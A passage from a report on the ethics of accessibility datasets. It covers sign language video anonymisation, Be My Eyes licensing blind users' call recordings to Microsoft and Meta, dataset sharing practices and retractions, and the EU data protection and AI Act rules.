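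The researchers then used the German weather forecasts to measure how grey shading affected sign recognition. They scored models by word error rate, which is the number of signs a model gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number of signs in the correct answer. The rate was 43.8% with unaltered video, 44.1% with grey shading over the face alone and 48.0% with shading over the whole picture.

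More data could make up for some of this loss. A model trained on video with whole-picture shading beat one trained on two-thirds as much unaltered video. If people contributed as willingly as they said they would in the survey, a public collection might grow by a similar proportion, about half. But the advantage appeared with small training sets, and the researchers do not report it for larger ones.

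These results are encouraging, but the two experiments did not cover all the same disguises. Shading only the face barely affected recognition, but the signers never tried it. They did try the tiger, which the researchers never tested on a recognition model. The error rate is also based on signs, so it would probably miss much of the grammar lost when the face is shaded. The study also did not check whether a friend could still recognise someone under the shading. *American Sign Language Video Anonymization* (2021) describes a better test, in which participants watched disguised videos and tried to pick the signer from a line-up of photos.

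Another approach is to discard the picture and keep only the positions of points on the body. Desai and colleagues' model that used only these positions was right 59.5% of the time, less than four percentage points below the one that used full video. In Atwell and colleagues' tests, the two models were about equally accurate for men, but for women accuracy fell from 59.1% with full video to 52.0% with body positions alone. The test included so few people that this may be due to chance, but it is a reason to check whom a privacy measure harms.

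Newer methods generate a different person. *Pose-Based Sign Language Appearance Transfer* (2024) gives one signer's movements the appearance of another. This made it harder for software to identify signers, but it also made sign recognition worse. In *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2026), Egin, Tangherloni and Dantcheva replace a face with an invented one that keeps the original expression, age, gender and race. They tested it on people talking to a camera. Signers would be harder because their hands often pass in front of their faces. *Diverse Signer Avatars with Manual and Non-Manual Feature Modelling* (2025) describes a way to generate signers of varied appearance while preserving the facial and body movements that carry grammar.

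Even a perfect replacement face might not hide a signer's identity, because people also have their own way of moving. In *Diffusion-Based 3D Sign Language Motion Anonymization*, Dai and Sako (2026) try to alter those habits without changing the meaning, which is difficult because the same movements identify the signer and form the signs. They describe their work as a feasibility study.

A program that can put a stranger's face on a signer can also make a real person appear to sign something they never said. *SignMimic* (September 2026) presents a system for generating signing videos that might one day appear in newsrooms, but it leaves consent and watermarking to future work. People whose faces are already in public datasets are most at risk, and better ways of disguising faces would come too late to protect them.

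### Who owns the videos

A steward who finds a letter in a photo of a mug can mask the letter or drop the photo, as with the documents in VizWiz-Priv. There is not yet a dependable equivalent for signing videos, and the BU Deaf Center's *Who Owns Sign Language Data?* (2021) goes further and calls the data "impossible to anonymize". Contributors therefore have to be protected by informed consent, limits on use and a say for the community in what happens to the data later.

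The 2021 analysis by Bragg and colleagues, four of whom are deaf and five hearing, is mainly about that last part. They set out problems of fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (the "FATE" of the title) without claiming to solve them. One of their most useful points is that people who argue over who "owns" a dataset may want different things. They distinguish five kinds of ownership, which apply to ASL Citizen roughly as follows:

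| Kind of ownership | What it covers | Who has it in ASL Citizen |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Storing the data and giving others access | Microsoft |
| Legal | Responsibility for the data and the right to act against misuse | Mainly Microsoft |
| Monetary | Earning money from the data | Microsoft |
| Cultural and linguistic | Claims based on Deaf people's relationship to their language | Deaf communities, with no stated powers |
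| Perceived | Whom the public regards as the owner | Unclear |

Sign language videos raise a question of cultural ownership that photos of mugs and keys do not. Schools and governments have long suppressed sign languages, and Deaf people have kept them alive. Some people see it as appropriation when hearing people build careers or products on signing and Deaf people gain little. Bragg and colleagues suggest that a project can ease this concern if Deaf people lead it or play a significant part, if a Deaf organisation owns the data, or if money goes to Deaf organisations. Involving Deaf people in ASL Citizen did not give them control over the finished dataset.

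Control matters because signers may object to how their videos are used even if nobody recognises them. A hospital might replace a human interpreter with cheap translation software that works badly, and the person choosing it usually couldn't judge its quality. But good software could give deaf people more privacy, because in a small community the same interpreter may be present at someone's divorce hearing, doctor's appointment and job interview.

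Some objections to community ownership are practical. An owner has to pay for servers, guard against break-ins and answer for misuse, which could overwhelm a small charity. Restricting access also shuts out Deaf developers along with everyone else. But open access helps them only if they have the training to use the data, and Bragg and colleagues warn that hearing people may outnumber deaf people in a system open to all.

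Criticism of hearing-led work has continued. *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (2024), a Deaf-led review of more than 100 papers, found that most tried to solve communication barriers that researchers thought Deaf people faced, and concluded that the field makes no deliberate effort to include Deaf people. In *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies* (2026), Tang and Piper studied 13 deaf people in China who make online videos. They describe sharp scepticism in deaf communities about signing avatars and tools such as SignGemma, an ASL-to-English model that Google announced in 2025. The British Deaf Association has also published a discussion paper on AI and British Sign Language, which is cited in the survey *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (2026).

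A workable compromise might be to divide ownership, with Microsoft still storing ASL Citizen and carrying the legal risk while a Deaf organisation decides on new uses, including Microsoft's own commercial ones. No organisation speaks for every signer, so contributors would still need to give their own consent. The organisation could not recall copies or undo the licence granted by the 52 people already in the dataset, but Microsoft could still agree to ask it before using their videos in new ways.

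## Be My Eyes and Meta: data held by companies

Be My Eyes may pass recordings of blind users' calls with volunteers to AI developers unless the users opt out. These users usually call to find something out, such as which tin is soup, whereas the signers in ASL Citizen knew they were recording videos for a dataset. The public cannot download the call recordings, which protects callers from strangers but also prevents outside researchers from checking what the recordings reveal or whether they improve anything.

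### How the service works

Hans Jørgen Wiberg, a Danish furniture craftsman who was losing his sight, launched Be My Eyes in 2015. The app connects a blind or low-vision person with a sighted volunteer who speaks the same language. The two talk while the volunteer watches live video from the caller's phone, but the caller can't see the volunteer. The company records the calls. By 2026, more than a million blind and low-vision people and ten million volunteers had joined, according to Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation*.

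In 2023, Be My Eyes added Be My AI, which describes photos using a model from OpenAI. Both services are free to blind users, and businesses such as Microsoft pay to answer customer-service calls through the app. In a spring 2024 interview on the Accessibility and Gen AI Podcast, chief executive Mike Buckley said he would not charge blind people because so many are out of work or underemployed. He also said, "We've been offered millions of dollars for our data." He said he did not want to license it to 50 companies but would consider two or three he trusted.

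The company's policy already allowed this. In a summary of its terms, Be My Eyes (2023) had reserved the right to share call video and photos with outside developers. Some users found this out only by reading the small print. In *Be My Eyes and privacy*, a May 2024 discussion on the AppleVis forum, blindpk (2024) asked the company whether people could opt out. The company replied that it was not training AI on their photos but might do so later, and that nobody could opt out of having photos stored. blindpk objected that blind users "cannot always control what we're taking pictures of". Another user asked how anyone could keep private details out of a photo they were sending to find out what was in it.

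Others in the discussion were less worried. One woman photographed food packets well away from any papers and thought people should take some responsibility for what they sent, though she still wanted them to have a choice about whether it was used for training. Another said she didn't care, because phones and social media already gave away more.

### Three announcements

On 25 July 2024, Wiberg (2024) told users in an email, *An Important Message for All Users of the Be My Eyes App*, that the company planned to offer call video to organisations training AI. The email contained a personal link for opting out, followed by "But we hope you will not opt out." The next day, Be My Eyes (2024) made the plan public. People who opted out would keep full use of the app.

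The company excluded photos sent to Be My AI and the AI's descriptions of them for a technical reason, saying they were unlikely to be useful for training and might reinforce the biases of existing models. That reason would no longer apply if developers came to want the photos, so users who care about the exclusion may want to watch for changes to it.

In October 2024, Be My Eyes (2024) announced that it would provide video to Microsoft to improve how AI understands and describes scenes for blind and low-vision people. The agreement ruled out using the video for marketing or "any other non-training purposes".

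On 27 February 2026, Be My Eyes (2026) announced a similar agreement with Meta, which makes AI glasses under the Ray-Ban brand. Meta would use the "multimodal video data" to make its glasses and other technology more accessible, and to help its models with "a number of general tasks". The agreement prohibits using the data for marketing or profiling.

The purpose had therefore widened. Meta may use the recordings for general purposes from the start, so they are not disability-first. The companies have announced the terms in a few sentences each and have not published the contracts, so it is hard to tell whether the two sets of restrictions differ in substance or only in wording.

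### The argument for sharing

Be My Eyes argues that AI will repeat the history of the web, where developers left accessibility until later and most sites still have barriers. It says models trained on data without blind people in it will fail them. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, an American membership organisation, endorsed the company's principles in the July announcement and urged other companies to follow its example.

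Microsoft's *Disability data* provides good evidence of the failure, citing the company's own finding that models recognised disability objects about 30% less accurately. The finding appears to come from the CLIP study, which used still images and nearly closed the gap on clear surfaces with five examples of each object. The study does not show that developers need thousands of recorded phone calls.

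A better reason to want the recordings is the conversation in them. According to Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Partners With Microsoft To Help Train AI Models*, the data includes what callers and volunteers say to each other. A volunteer can tell someone to move the phone left or turn the box over, which is help that Be My AI users in the Maryland study often lacked. Neither VizWiz nor ORBIT contains conversations like these. Unfortunately, people also give their names and talk about their lives in them.

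Less convincingly, Wiberg also argues that the recordings could help correct AI models' biased descriptions of blindness and sometimes offensive language. Recordings of people sorting their shopping seem an indirect way to do that. Be My Eyes credits 19,000 blind testers with persuading OpenAI to allow fuller descriptions of people's faces. They had joined a test and given feedback, so their success better supports inviting people to take part than using calls they made for another reason.

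### What happened to the promises

The current privacy policy took effect on 1 September 2026. The table compares it with what the company promised in July 2024.

| July 2024 promise | September 2026 position |
|---|---|
| Not to share Be My AI photos or descriptions for training, except in tests with separate permission | Company still rules out training on them |
| To let users opt out for past, present and future videos | Users can opt out by email, but the company cannot recall videos it has already shared |
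| To set a timetable by January 2025 for deleting "all image data" | Company deletes Be My AI inquiries after 60 days but keeps call recordings indefinitely unless the caller objects |
| To name the companies that receive data | Policy names Microsoft; a separate announcement names Meta |
| To make recipients delete the data after training and not use it for advertising | Company still requires both |

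The 60-day limit on Be My AI inquiries is an improvement for people like blindpk. But Be My Eyes doesn't seem to have kept its deletion promise for calls, unless "all image data" never included video. Call recordings are what the company shares with AI developers, and they have no deletion date.

In 2023, Be My Eyes said it did not sell personal information. In its *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company concedes that licensing videos "may be considered a sale" and that it may receive payment. This is more candid, but anyone who joined on the earlier assurance might reasonably feel that the terms have changed.

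The legal terms also favor the company. Under Be My Eyes' binding *Terms of Service* (2026), callers own their recordings but grant the company a "perpetual, irrevocable, exclusive, worldwide license" to them and waive their privacy rights in them. The limits on what AI developers may do are in the privacy policy, which the company states "is not a contract and does not create any legal rights" beyond those the law already provides. Be My Eyes can change the terms without users' consent, although it promises to email them about important changes. If another company buys it, users' data could be part of the sale.

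The word "exclusive" is odd for a company that wants more disability data in the world. Taken literally, it could stop a caller from licensing the same recording to a university or to a dataset run by blind people.

### Names in the picture and the sound

Be My Eyes removes personal information from the metadata, the information attached to a video file, such as the account it came from. This does not remove faces in the picture or names spoken aloud, so the word "anonymized" in Double Tap's summary of the Microsoft agreement is too strong.

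The company is clearer about this in its privacy policy, where it warns that it cannot guarantee to remove "all, or even most" of the personal information in a video, and that a caller's mail or prescription may be shared if it appears on camera. It uses automated tools to look for and exclude sensitive videos, but has not published how many they miss.

Checking a year's calls by hand would take about 25 people working full time. Buckley put the number of calls at more than a million a year and the average length at about three minutes, so watching each call once would take some 50,000 hours. ORBIT's researchers could watch every video because they had fewer than 5,000 to release. The company could still check every recording it hands over if it shared a smaller number.

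Instead, it advises callers not to show addresses, bank details or medicines. This is sensible when talking to a stranger, but it rules out most letters and pill bottles, so callers who follow the advice lose part of what makes the service useful.

The recordings also include volunteers' voices. Under the terms, volunteers give any rights they have in a recording to the caller and accept that the caller licenses it to the company. Under the policy, blind or low-vision users can have a recording deleted, but volunteers have no equivalent way to remove their voices.

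Bystanders have even less protection because they have agreed to nothing and may not know about the call. The terms require callers to guarantee that their videos do not violate anyone's privacy rights. A blind caller who cannot see who has walked into the shot has little basis for that guarantee. The company has the recording and could check much more easily.

Volunteers can also make callers' videos public, a risk that no agreement with Microsoft or Meta would address. In Double Tap's *Balancing Kindness and Privacy*, Buckley discusses a small number of volunteers who recorded calls with blind people and posted them on TikTok. Be My Eyes treats this as a breach of its terms and responds with takedown requests, monitoring and education for volunteers.

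### Counting silence as agreement

An opt-out counts anyone who misses the email or doesn't answer it as willing, which can be misleading. In the AccessShare study, only two of the 13 participants answered the consent email, so an opt-out would have counted the other 11 as agreeing. Yet six of the ten who discussed consent with a researcher withheld some or all of their photos.

VizWiz users had to accept or decline a disclaimer, and about a quarter declined. Be My Eyes has not published how many of its users have opted out. Even a very low figure would be hard to interpret, because the users who have not opted out would include both people who support the plan and people who have never heard of it. Users who joined after July 2024 did not receive Wiberg's email, and Double Tap reports that about 16,000 new users now join each month.

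One argument for the opt-out is that it brings in calls from a wider range of people than asking for volunteers, who are often unusually confident with technology, as ORBIT's contributors were. Wiberg's email was also more direct than most companies would have been, and opting out costs users nothing. But opting out keeps all of a user's recordings from being shared only if they do it before the first transfer. Someone who opts out in 2026 can stop future sharing, but any recordings already with Microsoft or Meta stay there until those companies delete them.

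Be My Eyes could instead ask at the end of each call whether it may share the recording, while the caller still remembers what was said. The app already lets people rate calls, so it could add the question there. Most people might say no or skip it, but if callers agreed to share 1% of a million calls a year, that would produce 10,000 recordings, more than twice as many videos as ORBIT released.

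In the part of its policy on transferring data from Europe, the company also argues that people who register as blind have "manifestly made public" that fact by choosing a service for blind people. This is a poor description of what callers think they are doing, whether or not it satisfies data protection law.

The policy also states that the company does not use disability status to select videos for licensing. This offers callers little protection, because only blind and low-vision people are allowed to make the calls. Any developer who receives a recording knows that the caller is blind or has low vision, and wants the recording for that reason.

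### What the companies have not published

None of the three announcements gives a price, and neither Microsoft nor Meta has said whether it paid. Callers receive no share, because their licence is royalty-free. Money from the agreements could benefit them indirectly by helping to keep the service free. Microsoft and OpenAI are also the first backers of a new Be My Eyes Foundation, set up to fund free assistive tools.

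The companies have not disclosed how many recordings were shared either. Recipients must destroy the recordings after use, but the published terms include no deadline and no mention of an outside audit. Deleting the files would not remove anything a model had learned from them.

The biggest omission is that neither Microsoft nor Meta has published a test comparing a model trained on the recordings with one trained without them. They could test both models on ORBIT or on the Ask&Prompt conversations and publish the scores without releasing any calls. Until they do, the claim that callers' recordings make AI better for blind people is plausible but unsupported.

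Blind people do have some power over these decisions. In 2024, Be My Eyes gave the blind members of its board "ultimate authority" over the use of data for AI training, including a veto. That is more formal control than the VizWiz or ORBIT contributors had. *Toward Disability Data Justice* (2025) goes further and calls for disabled people to control and govern data about themselves. A veto held by a few board members meets that demand only partly, since the company has not explained how callers could replace them or learn how they voted on the Meta agreement.

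Data collection may lead some people to use the service less. An American Foundation for the Blind study with data from 2023 quotes a participant who avoided using it for work for this reason. Still, nearly everyone in the study who had tried Be My AI said something good about it.

### 15,000 pairs of glasses

In August 2026, Meta announced a gift of 15,000 pairs of Ray-Ban Meta glasses to Vision Ireland, the country's national sight loss charity, enough for every blind and visually impaired adult it supports. The glasses have a camera and an AI assistant that can read text and identify objects on request. According to Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), the company will pay for training, while the charity handles applications, hands out the glasses and runs a helpdesk. Audacy's *Meta donates free Ray-Ban AI glasses to every blind veteran* reports that Meta had announced a similar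 programme in the United States, for which more than 130,000 blind veterans are eligible.

The benefits could be large. Brian Manning, a user quoted in Meta's announcement, no longer waits for someone to read him a letter or tell him what is in the fridge. The glasses also leave both hands free, which matters to someone holding a cane or a guide dog's harness.

Meta's announcement does not explain what data the company will collect from the people who receive the glasses. The charity Vision Ireland describes them as "built with privacy in mind" in *The Meta Glasses Launch* but gives no details. An Irish Examiner columnist called the enthusiasm of the charity's chief executive "a gift to a product" that had suffered from bad publicity. Three months earlier, a politician quoted by TheCork.ie (2026) said that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties considered AI glasses "creepy", while accepting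 that they had important uses for people with sight loss.

*For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought* (Aboulafia, 2026) argues that companies use accessibility to make intrusive products respectable. Aboulafia, who works on disability rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, cites press reports of an internal Meta memo on adding facial recognition to the glasses. The memo reportedly proposed introducing the feature first to attendees of a conference for the blind. She also points out that only a small light shows that the glasses are recording, so a blind passer-by would not know. Her strongest point is that a tool can be accessible without being intrusive, and blind people should not have to accept a bad privacy policy to get help with reading.

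The Be My Eyes agreement may also cover calls made on the donated glasses. Wearers can call a Be My Eyes volunteer by voice, and the privacy policy has no general exception for calls made through glasses. Meta could therefore receive recordings of these calls as training data, unless the wearer has opted out.

### Reading use as dependence

Nic Steenhout, a disabled activist, worries about what someone could infer from how people use the glasses. In his newsletter piece *Disability, Meta glasses, datasets, and MAiD* (2026; MAiD stands for medical assistance in dying), he imagines a blind person asking about a grocery label, a bus stop, a doorway and something on the kitchen counter. Each request reveals little, but thousands of them could show how often the person asks for help, with what and where, and somebody might treat that record as a measure of how dependent the person is.

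He separates four things that are easy to run together. They might look like this for someone who often asks the glasses to read tins:

1. The camera and microphone pick up the kitchen shelf and the question.
2. Meta retains some of this, perhaps only the recording of the question.
3. Somebody infers from a year of such questions that the wearer cannot cook alone.
4. An insurer or a benefits office acts on that inference.

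Steenhout describes a possibility and says explicitly that he is not claiming it has happened. He gives no example of Meta measuring anyone's dependence or of an insurer using such a measure.

The earlier steps are easier to document. Steenhout reports that in April 2025 Meta stopped letting US users of the glasses' voice features opt out of the storage of their recordings, which Meta can keep for up to a year. Those settings applied to US users, so they do not show what Meta keeps in Ireland.

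It would be easy to infer that a wearer is blind. On a 2024 National Federation of the Blind podcast, host Jonathan Mosen pointed out that linking a Be My Eyes account to the glasses is a clear signal of this. He wanted Meta to use that signal to give fuller descriptions, and Buckley replied that his engineers had discussed the idea the week before. This inference would help the wearer, and forbidding it would make the glasses worse. The danger comes from using the same information for a purpose the wearer did not choose.

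Inferring dependence would be much less reliable, because people may ask for help with things they could manage without it. Manning, for example, now asks the glasses about things "on impulse". A log of his requests would probably show him seeking help more often than before, but he describes the change as doing things for himself.

An official could misread such a log, taking frequent requests as proof that someone cannot live alone or successful ones as proof that they no longer need support. One of the blind people Sharma and colleagues interviewed already feared that he could lose his disability benefits over a photo of an expensive dinner. Steenhout thinks other disabled groups also have a stake in the programme, because a method developed on blind people could later spread to them. He is neither blind nor in Ireland, and he wants blind people there to make the decisions about the programme.

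Neither Meta nor Vision Ireland appears to have replied to him publicly. The ban on profiling in the Be My Eyes agreement covers the recordings that Be My Eyes supplies, but not what Meta collects through its own glasses. Vision Ireland could ask Meta for a similar ban covering the 15,000 people it is enrolling. Meta would lose little by agreeing if it has no plans to estimate its users' abilities from their questions.

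## Norms for sharing: practice, law and proposals

There is no common rule on what a data steward may release, so Microsoft, Be My Eyes and the university teams each wrote their own terms. For decades, stewards of accessibility datasets have decided what to release, usually without explaining their choices. The fullest record of those choices is the 2021 review of 137 datasets by Kamikubo and colleagues.

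### What stewards have shared

From November 2017 to March 2020, the reviewers searched the web with terms such as "dyslexia" and "dataset", went through online repositories and conference libraries, and followed up researchers who had shared data before. Some libraries had no way to search for datasets, so the reviewers scanned the publications by hand. The work was slow because many stewards mention their data only in a footnote.

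Students then recorded who contributed to each dataset, how many contributors it had, what kind of data they gave, how outsiders could get it and whether the researchers reported ethics approval. The first coders agreed well but still made many errors, so a student with more experience in accessibility checked the entries. The collection is incomplete and has little information about data inside commercial products.

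A year later, Kamikubo, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Representativeness in Accessibility Datasets*, used an enlarged collection of 190:

| How outsiders could get the data | 137 datasets, 1984–2020 | 190 datasets, 1984–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct download | 52 (38%) | 84 (44%) |
| On request | 27 (20%) | 41 (22%) |
| No sign of an intention to share | 58 (42%) | 65 (34%) |

The apparent progress may only reflect which datasets are easy to find. If the larger collection includes all of the earlier one, 46 of the 53 added datasets were available in some form. By then, stewards could submit their own datasets, and those who share their data are the most likely to submit it.

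Sharing practices varied widely between communities. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people contributed to 44 of the 137 datasets, and outsiders could download 23 of these and request nine more. Computational linguists and computer vision researchers shared most of the downloadable ones. Seven of the 11 datasets from blind and low-vision people were downloadable, although the review elsewhere describes these datasets as "typically not shared". None of the five datasets on developmental disabilities or the three on learning disabilities was available at all. Children contributed to many of them, so parents would have had to agree. These disabilities are also often invisible, so contributors have more to lose if someone recognises them.

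Researchers in human-computer interaction seem to share accessibility data less than other data. Kamikubo and colleagues compare a survey of 509 papers on wellness, accessibility and ageing, three of which (0.6%) had public data, with a survey of 373 authors at the same conference, 80 of whom (21%) had shared raw data. The real gap is probably smaller, because one survey counted papers while the other asked authors, and people who share data may be more willing to answer questions about it.

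Only 49 of the 137 datasets had reported ethics approval, including 22 of the 52 that anyone could download and three of the 44 from deaf and hard-of-hearing people. Some of the others probably had approval that went unreported, since some American funders require it before they release funding. Others may have lacked it because the signers were members of the research team. But approval of a study does not settle whether the data can be published. If the consent form did not mention sharing, or promised that the data would stay within the team, the steward cannot release it later.

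The datasets were mostly small. The median had 20 disabled or older contributors, and the most common number was three. Twenty-one datasets had three people or fewer, and 15 of those were recordings of sign language. Contributors to such small datasets are easy to recognise. Seven datasets had more than 1,000 contributors, typically because people had used an app or website in daily life, as with VizWiz. The largest covered 17,843 people whom researchers had classed as having Parkinson's disease based on web searches such as "I have Parkinson's". People in very large datasets may not know that they are included.

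### Who the datasets represent

In the 2022 study by Kamikubo and colleagues, 54.2% of the 190 datasets had information about contributors' gender, 46.8% about their age and 4.7% about their race. For 37.4%, there was no information on any of these or on education.

Where stewards reported gender, men and boys made up 60.1% of contributors in the average dataset. The imbalance was greatest in datasets on developmental disabilities (27.9% women and girls) and autism (33.1%). Doctors diagnose autism far more often in boys, partly because current criteria may miss how it appears in girls. Datasets limited to diagnosed people would leave out any girls the criteria miss. Datasets from blind and low-vision people were evenly balanced by gender, but two-thirds of these datasets lacked age information because apps like VizWiz didn't collect it.

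Only nine datasets reported race, eight of them from American institutions and one from Britain. One steward supplied a spreadsheet with a "1" in the race column for every participant and no explanation of what it meant.

Reporting these characteristics more fully would help, but it would also make people easier to identify. Stewards may already be withholding datasets for this reason. Of the unshared datasets, 69.2% had information on at least one of these characteristics, compared with 57.1% of the downloadable ones. Giving ages in bands, such as 31 to 45, is a possible compromise, but only seven of the 89 datasets that reported age did so. About a third listed each person's age.

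A more representative dataset doesn't always fix the software. The study recounts a simulation by Jutta Treviranus, a researcher in inclusive design, in which models for driverless cars ran over a wheelchair user who was propelling themselves backwards. After she added more examples of wheelchair users to the training data, the models made the same mistake with more confidence. She suspected that people who travel backwards were still too rare in the data.

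The Maryland group behind both studies launched IncluSet, a catalogue that helps people find existing data. It links to datasets without storing them, and anyone can suggest one for the team to review. The team labels the entries in a format that general search engines can read. A steward can therefore let others know that a dataset exists without releasing it, which could spare a small community another round of filming the same things.

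### Four risks

People are easiest to re-identify in small groups. Studies of how blind people navigate usually report each participant's age, gender, degree of sight, age at onset and mobility aid, and the researchers' address shows roughly where the participants live. Suppose a city has 2,000 blind adults. If half are women, a tenth of those women are in their forties, and one in 20 of that group has a guide dog, only five people are women in their forties with guide dogs. If one in five of them has been blind from birth, adding that detail narrows the description to one person. Age bands protect participants by leaving several people in each group, but in a population this small the bands would have to be so wide that they would tell researchers very little.

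Re-identifying someone in the dataset discloses their disability, because being in it shows that they are disabled. Disability can also be disclosed through inference. For the Parkinson's dataset, researchers inferred disability from words that 17,843 people had typed into a search engine. Such inferences can be wrong, and people wrongly labelled as disabled may be harmed as much as those labelled correctly.

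Discriminatory systems can harm even people who never contributed data. Of the 137 datasets, 58 included a control group, usually people without the disability. Scientists need such a group for comparison, but it also lets developers train software that detects a disability. One dataset records the typing of people with and without Parkinson's disease, in the hope of earlier diagnosis. An employer could in principle apply a model trained on it to job applicants' typing. Removing the contributors' names would not prevent this, and their consent could not cover the applicants.

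Reuse beyond the original purpose is harder to predict. Someone who gives a recording to help build a speech aid may later find that a company has used it to train a general assistant. This risk grows with time, since neither the steward nor the contributor can list uses nobody has invented yet. Consent forms add to the problem when they cover sharing "data" without specifying whether that means a table of results or the videos themselves.

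### The autism face dataset

In 2019, a retired engineer named Gerald Piosenka downloaded more than 2,900 photos of children's faces from the web without asking for consent, labelled half of them autistic and posted them on Kaggle. Researchers used the collection to train models meant to recognise autism from a face. In December 2025, The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reported that the publisher had retracted five publications that used the photos and planned to retract 33 more. By March 2026 it had nearly finished the retractions, according to Medical Brief's *Why dozens of autism publications were retracted*.

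Tim Kersjes, who leads research integrity work at Springer Nature, confirmed two reasons. There was no consent or ethics approval for the photos, and no evidence that the labels were true. Piosenka had taken the "autistic" half from websites about autism, which also show siblings, friends and models. For the same reason, the collection would not have qualified for the review of 137 datasets, which required explicit evidence that disabled people had contributed.

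When another Kaggle user objected, Piosenka answered that the photos were already public and that early detection would help autistic children. His good intentions do not resolve the objection, because a parent who posts a child's photo on a support group's page has not agreed to its use as an example of what autism looks like. The reports do not describe harm to any particular child, and such harm would be hard to trace because nobody has identified the children.

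The retractions also came late. The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the collection. Of these, 25 were in journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which later attached expressions of concern to 25 articles. Medical Brief reported that dozens of papers from other publishers still had no warning. Editors and reviewers could have asked where the photos came from, but Kersjes suggested that computer scientists may be less alert to such questions than psychiatrists or paediatricians. The researchers interviewed in Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* believe that unreliable data may affect thousands of papers across several repositories.

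### Ways to release a dataset

A steward can choose between four main routes:

| Route | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Open licence | Everyone's freedom to check results and build tools | The steward loses control and does not know who has copies |
| Controlled access | Contributors, from casual or anonymous misuse | Staff time, delays and the exclusion of some useful developers |
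| Hidden test set | Contributors, because the images stay with the steward | Nobody can train on the data, and the steward has to run the tests |
| No release | Contributors, from everyone outside the team | Others cannot check the results and may have to collect the data again |

An open licence suits images such as a photo of a mug on a bare table, where recognising the owner would do little harm. It also lets people who would never apply for access, such as hobbyists, use the images.

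Controlled access ranges from a real check to a formality. On TalkBank, an archive of recordings for communication research, users register, and some clinical recordings are open only to academic staff or people approved by an existing member. Other stewards give an email address but no rules about who qualifies. A test based on academic status is simple to apply, but it excludes disabled programmers without university posts, who may have the best reason to want the data. Judging the proposed use would be fairer.

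An agreement not to share data gives a steward grounds to complain about unauthorised copies but does not stop anyone from making them. In 2015, Kaggle hosted a contest to detect eye disease caused by diabetes, using images from a group of American clinics. Contestants had to register and agree not to share the images elsewhere. The blogger Smut Clyde (2026), in *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!*, reports that unauthorised copies are circulating, some of uncertain origin, and that several papers have described the images as public.

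With a hidden test set, developers send their model to the steward, who runs it on private images and returns only a score. This would suit the original photos behind VizWiz-Priv, which the team used for its own tests and could not publish. It also keeps the images out of training data, so the scores stay meaningful for longer. Many competitions use a weaker version, publishing the test images and withholding only the answers, which prevents cheating but gives contributors no privacy. Commercial models are harder to test privately because they usually run on the company's own servers. The steward would have to send the private images there, unless the company agreed to run the model somewhere the steward controls.

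Keeping data private protects the people recorded, but it can leave other developers with worse data, as has happened with stuttered speech. Tang and colleagues describe how companies have collected stuttered speech to improve voice recognition but often restrict access to it. Academics have mostly worked with public data, including clips from podcasts. One influential collection has no recordings of people who stutter, because its makers inserted artificial stutters into audiobook readings by 50 fluent speakers.

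Stewards can set different terms for different parts of a dataset. They could publish images of plain objects, require an application for footage of people's homes, and keep images of letters and prescriptions as a hidden test set. This takes more work than a single download page, but it would avoid releasing the most sensitive images as freely as those of plain objects.

### Why withdrawal fails

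Most consent forms include a promise that people can change their minds, but after publication a steward can delete only its own copy. For example, Kaggle had removed the original autism photos by May 2022 for breaking its rules, but Piosenka then put the files on Google Drive. Springer Nature found two apparent replicas posted by other Kaggle users, and these disappeared only after The Transmitter asked about them. According to Smut Clyde, one copy had grown to 3,374 images. Researchers were still publishing papers based on the photos in 2025.

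Creative Commons licences cannot be revoked for anyone who already has the material, so a contributor who withdraws from an openly licensed dataset has to rely on people who hold copies to delete the contributor's images voluntarily. Other researchers may have added labels to the images or combined them with another collection under a new name. Models trained on a photo also keep whatever they learned from it.

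Researchers have a reason to keep old versions of a benchmark dataset. If a steward removes 50 videos from a test set, new scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones, so a team that wants a fair comparison will look for the original files. A steward can reduce this problem by announcing regular new versions in advance and publishing the main models' scores on each one.

Controlled access makes withdrawal more realistic because the steward has a list of users and can tell them to delete a file, although the steward cannot check that they have done so. Withdrawal is most reliable before release, so stewards should leave time between collection and publication to tell each contributor what their images show.

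### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from using "special categories" of personal data, which include health data, unless an exception applies. The main exceptions for a dataset cover explicit consent, certain kinds of scientific research with safeguards, and information that the person has "manifestly made public". Be My Eyes relies on the last of these.

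A photo of a mug is not health data in itself, but in a folder of photos of an identifiable blind person's belongings it reveals a disability, and the GDPR's stricter rules for health data very probably apply. If nobody could reasonably identify the person, the GDPR would not apply at all. A steward therefore gains a lot by calling a dataset anonymous, so outsiders have good reason to check the claim. Replacing a name with a code such as P1 does not make the data anonymous if someone can still work out who P1 is.

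The GDPR also gives people the right to withdraw consent and to have their data erased. The right to erasure does not apply where erasure would seriously damage research. An organisation that has published the data must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it about an erasure request. This duty achieves little for an open dataset, because the steward has no record of who is using it.

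Companies can't easily check whether a system works worse for disabled people without data that reveals who is disabled. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, originally let only providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, process special categories of data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

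The conditions in the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
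- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

For systems outside the high-risk group, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. An app that misreads medicine labels in blurred photos could meet that test, but one that confuses two soft drinks probably wouldn't. The condition on synthetic data should be easier to meet for blind people's photos, because Chiu and colleagues' tests suggest that artificial flaws are a poor substitute for real ones.

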